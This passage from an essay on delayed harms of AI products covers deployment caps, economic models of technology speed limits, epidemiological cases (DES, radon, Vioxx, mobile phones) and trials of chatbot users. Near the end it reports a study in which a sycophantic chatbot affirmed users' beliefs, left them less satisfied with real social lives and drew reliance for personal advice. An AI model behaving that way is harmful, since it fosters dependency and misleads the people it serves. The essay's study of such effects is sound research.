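### A cap on pending exposures

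A much simpler rule does without the curve and the weights. Everyone exposed within the last latency period has a pending outcome. If each of them has a risk p, the expected number of harms among them is p times their number. Overseers can keep that number within a harm budget B by limiting growth:

new exposures within one latency period ≤ B / p

For p, the company should use the highest risk that seems plausible, not its best guess. With B = 50 and p = 1 in 1,000, the cap is 50,000 users. If the latency is 24 months, the company could add about 2,100 users a month, or enrol all 50,000 on the first day and then wait.

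The cap can rise as outcomes become known. Suppose the company enrols 50,000 people at once and none of them has come to harm after 24 months. By the rule of three, the risk is probably no higher than 3 in 50,000, so the cap rises to about 833,000. If another 24 months pass without harm, it rises to about 14.7 million. The cap therefore grows roughly 17-fold per latency period, doubling about every six months. This agrees with the earlier growth calculation, in which growth at that pace with no observed harms was still compatible with 48 harms.

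For the most serious harms, a clean record helps much less. If the harm is death, overseers might set B at 0.1, which allows only 100 people per latency period. Under the rule of three, it takes 3,000 clean outcomes to show that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, and collecting them at 100 people every 24 months would take 60 years. A company that wants to grow faster needs other evidence that the risk is low.

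The cap is also sensitive to errors in the estimated latency. Suppose the company expects harm to appear after 24 months, but it takes 36, and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. At month 24 the first 50,000 people look unharmed, so the company enrols another 833,000. By the time the first harms appear, about 880 people will have been harmed or will go on to be harmed, instead of 50. The company could avoid this particular mistake by delaying the expansion by a year to keep watching the first group.

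Like any limit on expected harm, the cap can allow a small chance of disaster, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance that a shared flaw hurts all 50,000 users. To guard against shared flaws, overseers would also need to limit how many people depend on the same model at once.

### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a similar question in economics, about new technologies in general. It separates learning by doing, which comes from using a technology more widely, from learning by waiting, which comes with time at a fixed scale. Expanding use risks entrenching something harmful, while waiting delays the benefits. The paper also allows for facts that only wide use and time together reveal, such as a side effect that takes time to appear. Rare, delayed harms are of this kind. One that affects 1 person in 100,000 after three years will not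 appear among a million users in the first month, and will probably never appear among a thousand users.

In the model, a firm chooses how widely to deploy a technology in each period and can never scale it back. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the firm knows at least as much as the regulator. The firm is more eager to expand than society is because it keeps more of the gains or bears less of the damage. The regulator can use taxes, caps or any combination of the two.

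Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives society the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator works out how fast she would expand the technology herself, given what she knows, and makes that path the cap. She revises it as evidence arrives and charges the firm nothing for staying below it. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing extra, and society does as well as if the regulator were in control. If the firm expands more slowly than the cap allows, it has a reason, such as private bad news or a wish to keep its options open. Society is more cautious than the firm, so it gains from the slower pace too. They also prove that, for technologies with a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace.

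*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows why a simple tax on development can fail on its own. In the worst case, a firm learns nothing for a while and then sees no bad news. Each quiet stretch makes the firm just optimistic enough to continue, and the eventual losses can be unlimited. Delayed harm can easily produce this pattern, because the absence of visible losses looks like good news until the harm appears. A hard limit stops the firm however optimistic it has become.

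The theorem supports the form of a speed limit but doesn't determine its value, which depends on the regulator's beliefs about the harm. The regulator must also be able to measure deployment and enforce an absolute cap. The model assumes that a company can't withdraw the technology, and the case for caution is weaker if it can. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. They add that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development now seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm. But three years without visible harm is weak evidence about harms that take longer to appear.

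### How slow is slow enough?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can switch one by one to a new technology that may later prove disastrous. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. In this model, the best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and to speed up adoption as years pass without one.

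In one example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot return to the old one. By Bayes' rule, one year without a disaster lowers the 20% only to about 19%, and 20 such years lower it to about 8%. At the best pace, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8. The best pace is slower when the technology adds more to growth because the potential damage grows with the technology's power, while a short delay gives up little of a very large future gain. If the damage in a disaster were smaller than the technology's output, faster growth would instead favour faster adoption.

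Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover harm only through real use. Under that assumption, if people can abandon the technology, full adoption can be best even when it will probably bring a loss at first.

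For example, suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period and has a 40% chance of also causing damage of 3. In the first period, full adoption loses 0.2 on average. But by the second period everyone knows whether the technology is harmful, and there is a 60% chance that it is safe and people keep the benefit of 1. Discounting that later benefit to 0.9 gives a total of −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.34, so full adoption is worthwhile on average.

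Gans's argument depends on harm appearing before the next decision. If the harm in this example took three periods to appear, people would lose 0.2 on average in each, and one informed period afterwards would no longer make up for the loss, leaving a total of about −0.1. More informed periods could make full adoption worthwhile again, but a limited release over the same three periods could also be worthwhile and would risk much less.

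How well a limited release reveals a harm depends on how common the harm is. If 5,000 people are followed for the full latency, there is a 99% chance of at least one case when the harm affects 1 person in 1,000, but almost certainly no case when it affects 1 in a million. Gans's case for wide use is therefore strongest for rare harms and for harms that arise only at scale. Detecting common late harms is limited more by time than by the number of users. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that regulators choose between immediate release and a test in a restricted "sandbox", and then approve or withdraw the system based on the results. If the sandbox closes before the latency has passed, the test can rule out only harms that appear sooner.

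### The cost of waiting

The main objection to all these limits is that delay also harms people. Bostrom (2026) makes this objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which is about AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day, and such an AI might cure many of the diseases that kill them. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his models, the best delay is usually short, at most a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

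In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, so his calculation leaves out the loss of future generations. He told a critic in the comments on the forum version that this is not the view he would endorse all things considered. For many settings, he prefers developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which leaves room for a cap on use. But a brief pause would be too short to reveal a harm that takes several years to appear.

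Limiting a system's use while outcomes are pending also withholds its benefits. Suppose a diagnostic assistant saves 2 lives per 10,000 patients, and doctors fear a late harm that would kill 10 per 10,000. If the chance that this harm is real is q, treating 10,000 patients before anyone knows saves 2 − 10q lives on average, which is a net gain only if q is below 20%. If q is 5%, a cap that keeps a million patients from using the assistant loses about 150 lives on average. If q is 40%, the cap saves about 200. This assumes that a smaller release would reveal the harm just as soon. Overseers therefore have a reason to set limits by a system's benefits as well as its risks, and to allow far more growth for a diagnostic tool that saves lives than for an entertainment app with the same suspected harm.

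The other objection is that rivals do not wait. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories racing from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts. This takes 18 months in the race and would take 69 under a common rule. The 18 months are an assumption taken from a published scenario, so the useful result is the size of the gap between the two figures. If one laboratory slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than under a common rule. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, would not slow the race. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

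This is a good argument for rules that bind every company, but it concerns the speed of development, whereas a cap on exposures limits how many people use a system while outcomes are pending. A company could obey the cap and continue its research. The company would still lose revenue to competitors that ignored the cap, and those competitors' users would bear the risk instead.

Rivalry also limits how long a country can wait if its rules do slow development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, considers an estimate that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. It finds that a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a delay of at most a year only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured that productivity. More productive research would not help with a harm that people can discover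 only by waiting 24 months. A country that stopped development for those 24 months would use up its one-year lead halfway through, unless its rivals had agreed to wait as well.

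## How has epidemiology found harms that took years to appear?

In 1971, three doctors in Boston linked a rare cancer in young women to diethylstilbestrol, or DES, a drug the women's mothers had taken during pregnancy about 20 years earlier. They found the link partly because the cancer was so unusual. DES also caused much more common harms, which took longer to find.

### Diethylstilbestrol

DES is a synthetic oestrogen first made in 1938. It was cheap, potent and unpatented. American doctors prescribed it to pregnant women from about 1940 to 1971, mainly to prevent miscarriage. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*, 5 to 10 million Americans were exposed to the drug in those years, counting both the mothers and their children.

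DES did not prevent miscarriages. UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018) recounts that the Chicago obstetrician William Dieckmann ran a randomised trial and reported in 1953 that the drug had no benefit. Doctors then prescribed less of it but did not stop, and ten years later the National Academy of Sciences still rated it "possibly effective". Nobody knew of any late harm in 1953, but the trial was reason enough to stop, because a drug with no benefit isn't worth even a small unknown risk. If doctors had acted on the trial, they would have spared everyone exposed over the next 18 years. Evidence of benefit usually arrives long before evidence of late harm, so overseers of AI systems could ask for evidence of benefit first.

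The cancer was clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina. Before 1966, Massachusetts General Hospital had never recorded a vaginal cancer of any kind in a woman under 50. Over the next three years, the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst saw several young women with the disease, and he and the pathologist Robert Scully published a description of seven patients. One patient's mother mentioned that she had taken DES while pregnant and wondered whether it was linked to the cancer.

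Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, tested the idea with a case-control study, which compares the pasts of people with and without a disease. They added an eighth patient from another hospital and matched each patient with four healthy women born in the same hospital within five days of her. They asked all 40 mothers about drugs, bleeding, earlier miscarriages, smoking and X-rays. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the 32 healthy women's mothers had.

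If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance that all seven mothers who took it would be mothers of patients is about 1 in 2.3 million. UChicago Medicine reports that one control mother took DES, rather than none, which would raise the chance to about 1 in 300,000 but would not change the conclusion.

The study had two weaknesses that a small p-value does not remove. Most of the cases used to test the hypothesis had also prompted it. And doctors gave DES to women who were bleeding or had miscarried before, so the troubled pregnancy, rather than the drug, might have led to the cancer. Herbst and his colleagues found that the cancer was also linked to bleeding and earlier miscarriages, but less strongly than to DES.

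Dieckmann's trial, designed to measure a benefit over nine months, later helped with the second problem for other harms. Chance had decided which of its mothers received DES, so researchers could compare exposed and unexposed daughters for harms that appeared over the next 50 years. From 1975, they traced 338 of the trial's exposed daughters and 298 of its unexposed ones, about four in five of those born alive. *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* (Hoover, Hyer and colleagues, 2011) combined them with two other groups of daughters and found similar results across the three groups for nearly every harm it studied.

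The US Food and Drug Administration responded to the 1971 study the same year by warning against using DES in pregnancy, although European doctors kept prescribing it until 1978. Doctors elsewhere began reporting cases to a registry, which held nearly 500 by 1981.

*Epidemiological studies of the effects of diethylstilboestrol* (1989) reports that exposed daughters had about a 1 in 1,000 risk of developing the cancer up to the age of 34, though some people had at first feared that a large share would develop it. Herbst's group concluded from this low figure that DES probably needs some other factor to cause the cancer. The daughters' risk has stayed above normal into their 40s and 50s.

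### What made the cancer visible

A risk of 1 in 1,000 is hard to detect by following people who were exposed. Herbst and his colleagues mention another Boston hospital that had treated 675 patients with DES. About 340 of the children would have been girls, so at that risk the hospital could expect about a third of a case. Even if it had followed every daughter, it would have had a 71% chance of finding no cases.

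Much larger studies have the same difficulty. Hoover and colleagues found four clear-cell cancers among 4,652 exposed daughters and none among 1,926 unexposed ones. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.37 to infinity, so that difference could easily be chance. Even after decades of follow-up, the result is convincing only in comparison with national cancer rates, which predict 0.102 cases in a group like the exposed daughters. The four observed cases are 39 times that number.

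The doctors in Boston knew from experience how rare it was. A specialist hospital sees many of a region's unusual cancers, so a handful of patients reached the same few doctors within three years. The patients' age also made them stand out. If the same tumours had appeared at 65, the doctors would probably have treated them as ordinary cases of a rare disease.

The 1971 study also relied on mothers to remember drugs they had taken about two decades earlier, because its patients were between 15 and 22 years old. Pregnancy is memorable and obstetricians keep records of it, but both sources had gaps even then. Herbst and colleagues (1972) obtained pregnancy histories from 66 patients' mothers. Of these, 49 had taken DES or a related drug and eight had taken neither. The other nine had received a drug for bleeding or an earlier miscarriage, but nobody could identify it. DES was sold under dozens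 of brand names, and the National Cancer Institute warns that most people who want to confirm an exposure today may be unable to.

An AI user is unlikely to remember which version of a model gave them advice 20 years ago. Companies' logs could identify the version, but only if someone keeps them that long.

### What if the disease had been common?

Hoover and colleagues also measured harms that many women suffer without exposure to DES. The last column below shows how much each harm would rise across a generation of women if 3% of them had been exposed before birth.

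| Outcome | Unexposed daughters | DES daughters | Rise across the generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cell cancer | about 0.002% | about 0.1% | about 115% |
| Breast cancer at 40 or older | 2.2% | 3.9% | about 2% |
| Infertility | 15.5% | 33.3% | about 3% |
| Preterm delivery, among women who gave birth | 17.8% | 53.3% | about 6% |

Clear-cell cancer is by far the smallest harm in the table, but its national rate would more than double. For every 1,000 exposed daughters, there was about 1 extra case of clear-cell cancer, compared with 17 extra cases of breast cancer and 178 extra women with infertility. Infertility would rise by only 3% nationally, which would be very hard to notice and could have many other explanations. Doctors treating an infertile patient also had no reason to ask what her mother had taken decades earlier.

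Doctors found many of the reproductive harms of DES because they were already examining women exposed to it in the womb, some of whom had developed a rare cancer. Clinical studies of these women soon showed malformations of the reproductive tract and complications in pregnancy, and the long-term studies began in the mid-1970s. If DES had caused only these more common harms, doctors might have taken decades longer to suspect it.

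A possible link with breast cancer took longer to study, partly because the daughters had to reach middle age, and it is still uncertain. The National Cancer Institute lists an American study from 2006 that found about twice the usual risk after 40, a European study from 2010 that found no difference, and a 2019 follow-up of the American study that found a smaller increase. Even though researchers knew the exposure and who had been exposed, after 50 years they still could not settle whether the drug raised the risk of a common disease by a factor of less than two.

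Monitoring an exposed group more closely can also create apparent harms. DES daughters had about twice the usual rate of precancerous changes in the cervix, but they also had more cervical smears. In the study by Hoover and colleagues, 68% of them had at least four smears in five years, compared with 61% of the unexposed women, so more screening may explain part of the higher rate. Screening does not explain the breast cancers, because the exposed women had no more mammograms than the others.

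Most of the late harms that people suspect AI of causing, such as weaker skills, loneliness or lost income, are common and have many other causes. They are more like infertility than clear-cell cancer in this respect, so an alert specialist is unlikely to discover them. Researchers would have to deliberately compare users with similar non-users. A rare and strange harm would still deserve more attention than the number of cases alone would justify, because it might lead researchers to a system that is also causing more common harms.

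### How early follow-up dilutes a late harm

Comparing users with non-users can still miss a late harm if the analysis ignores the delay. Suppose an exposure triples the risk of a disease, but only after the latency has passed. Before that, the relative risk, or the risk in exposed people divided by the risk in unexposed people, is 1. If s is the share of the exposed group's follow-up that falls before the end of the latency, and the background risk is constant, then:

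observed relative risk = s × 1 + (1 − s) × 3

If half the follow-up comes too early for the harm to appear, the observed value is 2 instead of 3. Fast growth in use makes this dilution much worse. If use doubles every six months and the latency is 24 months, 15/16 of the follow-up comes too early, and the observed value falls to about 1.13.

A relative risk of 1.13 takes far more evidence to detect. With two groups of equal size, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, a study needs about 35 cases of the disease in total to detect a relative risk of 3, about 74 to detect a relative risk of 2, and more than 2,000 to detect one of 1.13. Even with that many cases, small differences between users and non-users could by themselves produce an apparent increase of 13%.

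Analysts usually correct for this with a lag, which leaves out recent exposure, such as the last two years, so that people count as exposed only once enough time has passed. A lag that matches the latency removes the dilution, but if it is too long, people the exposure has already begun to harm still count as unexposed. If they account for 20% of the comparison group's follow-up and have three times the background risk, the comparison group's average risk is 1.4 times the true background. The observed relative risk is then 3/1.4, or about 2.1, instead of 3.

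A lag also guards against bias when the disease changes the exposure. Langholz, Thomas and colleagues (1999), in *Latency Analysis in Epidemiologic Studies of Occupational Exposures*, used a two-year lag in a study of uranium miners who died of lung cancer. Miners stopped work when they fell ill, while healthy miners kept breathing radon, a radioactive gas. Without the lag, recent radon exposure would have seemed to protect against cancer. With chatbots, the error could go in either direction. Someone sliding into depression might use a chatbot more in the months before diagnosis, making recent use look harmful, or might stop using it, making recent use look protective.

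### Latency curves

A lag assumes no effect before a certain date and full effect after it, but most harms build up and fade more gradually. Langholz and colleagues explain that this can't be measured by averaging the time between exposure and disease in people who had both, because the average depends on how long the study has lasted. Two years after an AI product launches, every known case will have a latency of less than two years, however slow the typical harm is, and the average will grow as the study goes on.

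Langholz and colleagues instead estimate a latency curve, which shows how strongly an exposure affects risk according to how long ago it happened. For a single exposure, such as the atomic bombs in Japan, the curve can be read almost directly from disease rates over time. Leukaemia among the survivors rose for some years and then fell back to about normal. When exposure lasts for years, each year's dose d gets its own weight w from the curve:

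effective dose now = Σ (dose in each past year × weight for how long ago it was)

relative risk = 1 + β × effective dose

Here β is the extra relative risk per unit of dose at the curve's peak. In the simplest useful version, the weight rises linearly from 0 to 1 and then falls linearly back to 0. The analyst tries many combinations of peak and end point and keeps the one that fits the data best.

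The analysis covered 2,704 male miners on the Colorado Plateau, in the western United States, who began mining after 1950, when radon measurements became available. By the end of 1990, 263 of them had died of lung cancer. The relative risk from a given exposure rose for about 8.5 years and returned to the background level after about 34 years. The data were inconsistent with an effect that stays at its peak forever.

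For example, if a miner received 100 working level months (the usual unit of radon exposure) in a single year, his relative risk of dying from lung cancer would peak at 1.74 after 8.5 years. It would fall to about 1.41 after 20 years and to 1 after 34 years. If he received the same dose twice, 5 and 20 years ago, each dose would have a little over half its peak effect, and his relative risk would be about 1.84. An analysis that added up the doses would count both at full strength.

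Both time estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the peak runs from 1.5 to 15.5 years. The interval for the return to background is narrower, from about 30 to 38 years, but it depends on the assumption that the effect ends. Langholz and colleagues also fitted a curve in which the effect halves every 8 years after its peak and never quite reaches zero. This curve described the data almost as well, and it leaves a small part of the risk after 34 years.

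How long an exposure's effect lasted also depended on the miner's age. It disappeared after about 29 years among miners who had reached their 60s, but lasted about 46 years among those in their 50s. Lung cancer becomes more common with age, so a falling relative risk doesn't necessarily mean fewer extra deaths. For example, a 41% increase in risk at 65 can mean more extra deaths than a 74% increase at 50.

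Regulators often use a cruder version that divides past exposure into a few time windows. *A discussion on the potential impact of residential radon exposure* describes the radon model of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which ignores exposure from the last five years. Exposure from 5 to 14 years ago counts in full, exposure from 15 to 24 years ago counts for 78%, and anything older counts for 51%. The effect of an old exposure therefore never disappears in this model, while the straight-line curve for the Colorado miners reaches zero after 34 years. The same article notes that miners also breathe radon at home for the rest of their lives, so the longer a study lasts, the less of the total risk comes from the mine. A long study of one AI product would face this problem sooner, because most of the product's users and non-users would soon be using other AI products.

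### How latency claims can mislead

When researchers don't know the latency, they can keep trying different lags until one gives a significant result. If they test four lags at the 5% level and there is no real effect, the chance that at least one looks significant is up to 19%. The chance is lower in practice because results at neighbouring lags resemble each other, but still above 5%.

The choice of lag can change the conclusion. *Ischemic Heart Disease in Workers at Mayak PA* studied heart disease among workers at a Russian nuclear complex, using lags of 0, 10, 20 and 30 years. Among men, radiation raised the risk of developing the disease at every lag. Among women, there was no significant effect at any lag shorter than 30 years. Reporting only the 10-year analysis would have suggested that the women were unaffected, while reporting only the 30-year one would have hidden the three that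 found nothing clear. The study reports all four, so readers can judge for themselves. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman recommended this kind of check, and Jacquez and colleagues followed his advice in their bladder cancer study.

Some studies of workers found more deaths from leukaemia among those exposed to formaldehyde, and others did not. Researchers who saw a link argued that leukaemia follows exposure after a fairly short latency, so an excess of deaths can fade as follow-up continues. Rhomberg, Bailey and colleagues (2011), in *Is exposure to formaldehyde in air causally associated with leukemia?*, called this a post hoc explanation, meaning one devised after the results were known. Latency arguments also leave a lot of room for interpretation in research on mobile phones, as Kundi and Hutter (2026) show in *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies on the Relationship Between Mobile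 Phone Use*.

 

Rhomberg and colleagues, who worked for the consultancy Gradient, accepted that scientists often revise a hypothesis to fit new data, but argued that the revised hypothesis then needs a test on data that played no part in shaping it. They also argued that inhaled formaldehyde hardly gets past the nose, so it has no plausible way to reach the bone marrow, and they attributed the excess deaths to chance or other causes. The US Environmental Protection Agency had weighed the same evidence and concluded that formaldehyde causes leukaemia in people.

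The latency argument was plausible, since leukaemia in atomic-bomb survivors also rose and then faded. But it explains why an excess disappeared and doesn't predict anything new. It would be much stronger if someone had specified the time window in advance and then found the excess in that window among a different group of workers.

### The 18 months in the Vioxx trial

A wrong estimate of how long a harm takes to appear can also make a product look safe for short-term use. Rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller made by Merck. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported on APPROVe, a trial that tested whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. For up to three years, 1,287 patients took rofecoxib and 1,299 took a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems affected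 46 patients on the drug and 26 on the placebo, so the rate was nearly twice as high on the drug. Merck withdrew it in September 2004.

The paper also stated that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months. This finding came from a post hoc analysis, supported by a test of whether the relative risk changed over time (p = 0.01). Merck, which faced thousands of lawsuits, argued in court that taking Vioxx for less than 18 months was safe.

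*A big Vioxx "oops" from the New England Journal of Medicine* (2006) reproduces the main part of a correction the journal published in June 2006. The study's methods section specified a test using the logarithm of time, but the reported result used time itself. On a logarithmic scale, the step from month 1 to month 6 is as large as that from month 6 to month 36, so the early months matter much more. The correct test gave a p-value of 0.07, which was not statistically significant, and the journal deleted the statements about 18 months.

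The correction did not show that the risk began at once, although some news reports said it did. CBS News' *Revised Study Reveals Vioxx Flaw*, for example, said the risk was elevated the whole time people took the drug. According to Physician's First Watch (2006), the journal's statistical consultant was more careful, writing that the data could not show that a shorter course was safe. Merck stood by its claim.

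The two groups had similar results in the first 18 months, but the trial was so small that this was only weak evidence that the drug was safe during that period. If rofecoxib had nearly doubled the risk from the first day, the expected number of events over those 18 months, at the rates in the trial, would have been about 29 on the drug and 15 on the placebo. A difference of that size reaches statistical significance only about half the time.

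The trial also stopped counting events 14 days after a patient's last dose. More patients stopped taking rofecoxib than the placebo (32% against 25%), and high blood pressure was one of the main reasons. The first analysis left out any heart attacks they had a few months later. Researchers later followed up most of the patients for at least a year after treatment. In the final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the drug raised the rate of heart attacks, strokes and related deaths by 79%. The relative risk did not change much over time, and the data were compatible with an early rise in risk that lasted for a year after people stopped taking the drug.

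Other trials gave similar evidence. AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals* summarises a combined analysis of rofecoxib trials lasting from four weeks to more than a year, which found that the relative risk of a heart attack did not depend significantly on a trial's length. The apparent latency of 18 months was probably mostly the time the trial needed to collect enough events.

AI companies could make the same mistake. If complaints about a companion chatbot become frequent only after a year, the harm may take a year to develop, or the product may have had too few users before then for anyone to notice. A company that assumed the first explanation might tell people that a few months of use is safe. To find out which explanation is right, it would have to keep following people who stop using the product, including those who stop because it harmed them.

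### Mobile phones and brain tumours

Researchers have looked for late harms from mobile phones for decades and mostly found none. In 2011, the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified radio-frequency fields as a possible cause of cancer in people, mainly because of studies linking phone use to brain tumours. Larger studies have since been largely reassuring. The Million Women Study in Britain followed 776,156 women for an average of 14 years and found about the same rate of brain tumours in phone users as in other women. MOBI-Kids, the largest case-control study of young people, mostly found slightly lower odds of a tumour among users.

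Kundi and Hutter, of the Medical University of Vienna, dispute the natural reading of these studies, which is that phones do not cause brain tumours or do so too rarely to matter much. They point out that brain tumours take around 30 years to develop, whereas few people used mobile phones before the mid-1990s. Nearly all the patients must therefore have had a growing tumour before they first used a phone, so the phone could not have started it but might have made it grow faster.

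Faster growth would bring the diagnosis forward without necessarily causing any extra tumours. Phone users would then have the tumour rate of slightly older non-users, and the measured relative risk depends on how the rate changes with age:

relative risk ≈ exp(slope × years by which diagnosis comes forward)

For adults, the slope is between 0.03 and 0.05 per year, so the relative risk would double only if phones brought diagnosis forward by about 14 years or more. Kundi and Hutter pooled four case-control studies of long-term users and found odds of glioma, a common type of brain tumour, 22% higher than in other people. They can reproduce this figure by assuming that phone use brings diagnosis forward by 32% of the time a person has used a phone. Ten years of use would then bring diagnosis forward by 3.2 years and raise the measured risk by only 10% to 17%.

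The same assumption gives a ratio close to 1 for the women in the British study, because at their ages the tumour rate levels off and later declines. For children it can give a ratio below 1, because some childhood brain tumours become rarer with age. A 12-year-old with the tumour rate of a 13-year-old would then have a lower rate than other 12-year-olds, so phones could appear to protect children even if they were speeding up tumours.

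The argument about age is sound, and it applies to any exposure that speeds up a disease already under way. If an AI system brought forward a breakdown that would have happened anyway, a study could miss it for the same reason. However, the model is weak evidence against phones. It can fit a ratio above, near or below 1, and Kundi and Hutter chose the 32% to match the result they wanted to explain. For children, they used 20%. They also left the cohort studies out of their pooled estimate, saying those studies could not contribute to it, and relied on case-control studies, in which patients may misremember how much they used a phone. They acknowledge that the hypothesis needs further tests, but they place more hope in laboratory work than in epidemiological tests, which they say would be difficult or hardly feasible.

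Their estimate of latency is also uncertain. They cite averages of 22 to 38 years, but also a median of about 9 years for fast-growing gliomas in people previously treated for another cancer. If some tumours develop that quickly, existing studies have already covered part of the period in which phones could have started them.

The null results are therefore strong evidence against any large increase in risk within about 15 years of use. They are much weaker evidence against tumours that take 30 years to appear, because the British study stopped following its participants in 2017, little more than 20 years after phones became common. If phones cause tumours after about 30 years, extra cases should begin to appear among the earliest heavy users during the 2020s and 2030s. If cancer registries still show no rise by then, a long latency will no longer explain its absence.

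## What is known about AI's effects on people after months or years?

ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so hardly anyone has used a modern chatbot for much more than four years. By comparison, researchers had 50 years to follow the daughters of women who took DES. A study can detect only harms that appear before it ends, and most experiments on chatbot users last about a month. The longer surveys last about a year. Two studies of doctors who use AI to find growths in the bowel ran for three years or more.

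### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a form of chat (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and a topic (anything, a daily personal question or a daily impersonal one).

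The differences between these groups were small. People who got personal questions ended the month slightly lonelier than those who chose their own subjects (regression coefficient 0.03). Among people who talked for equally long, those who used either voice ended slightly less lonely than those who used text. But the engaging voice led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, so this comparison leaves out any harm from the extra minutes.

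People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the month than people who used it less. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and people whose month went badly may have talked to the chatbot more as a result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight fall in average loneliness over the four weeks could be an effect of the chatbot or, as Fang and colleagues point out, of the season.

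Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested a chatbot at five levels of friendliness, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They set the level with a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to or subtracted from the language model's internal activity at different strengths. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each, for a short conversation every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

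In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. But people grew more attached as the weeks passed. They felt sadder about the end of their conversations, and more so with the warm versions. A company that tested preferences only in the first session would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warm versions and missed the growing attachment.

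Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who got a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want it more while liking it less. They call this pattern a signal of dependency, but it is not a diagnosis. Most of the rise in participants' sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose access.

The warm versions had no measurable effect on people's emotional health (estimate 0, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). People who discussed emotional topics ended the month 0.06 standard deviations worse off than people who discussed politics, which could mean that the emotional conversations did some harm or that the political ones did some good. Results from the group that had a single conversation support the second explanation, but the researchers did not randomise people between the two trials.

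The narrow interval rules out all but tiny average effects within a month, but it provides little information about rare, severe ones. If a warm chatbot lowered the emotional health of one user in 1,000 by three standard deviations, the average would fall by only 0.003 standard deviations.

The two trials also give some evidence on how much exposure these effects need. After four weeks of conversations, interest in having an AI companion in future was about 6 points out of 100 higher among people who had talked to a warm version. A month after a single conversation, there was no clear difference. A test based on single sessions would probably miss this effect however long the testers waited.

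Shorter trials have found that chatbots can make people feel better right after a conversation, but the effect may not last. In a week-long trial with 922 people, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people felt less lonely after 15 minutes with an AI companion than before. Kirk and colleagues also found that mood improved right after a conversation with a warm version, but the improvement shrank over the month and there was no lasting gain in health.

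*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study with a representative sample of Americans. People who used a sycophantic chatbot, which tends to affirm whatever the user believes, became less satisfied with their real social lives. They also became nearly as likely to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. When people could choose between chatbot styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood.

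### Paying people to stop

Researchers can also study long-term users by taking AI away from them. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and a browser extension blocked the main services.

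Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. That would move an average user from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also met more people in person, and some said they had gone to friends or colleagues for help they would normally have asked AI for. Their emotional state and broader well-being did not clearly change.

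Two weeks after everyone was free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. This may not be a lasting effect of the break, because the two-week group reported that they were still using AI less. Usage logs from the people who shared them also showed lower use in that group, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

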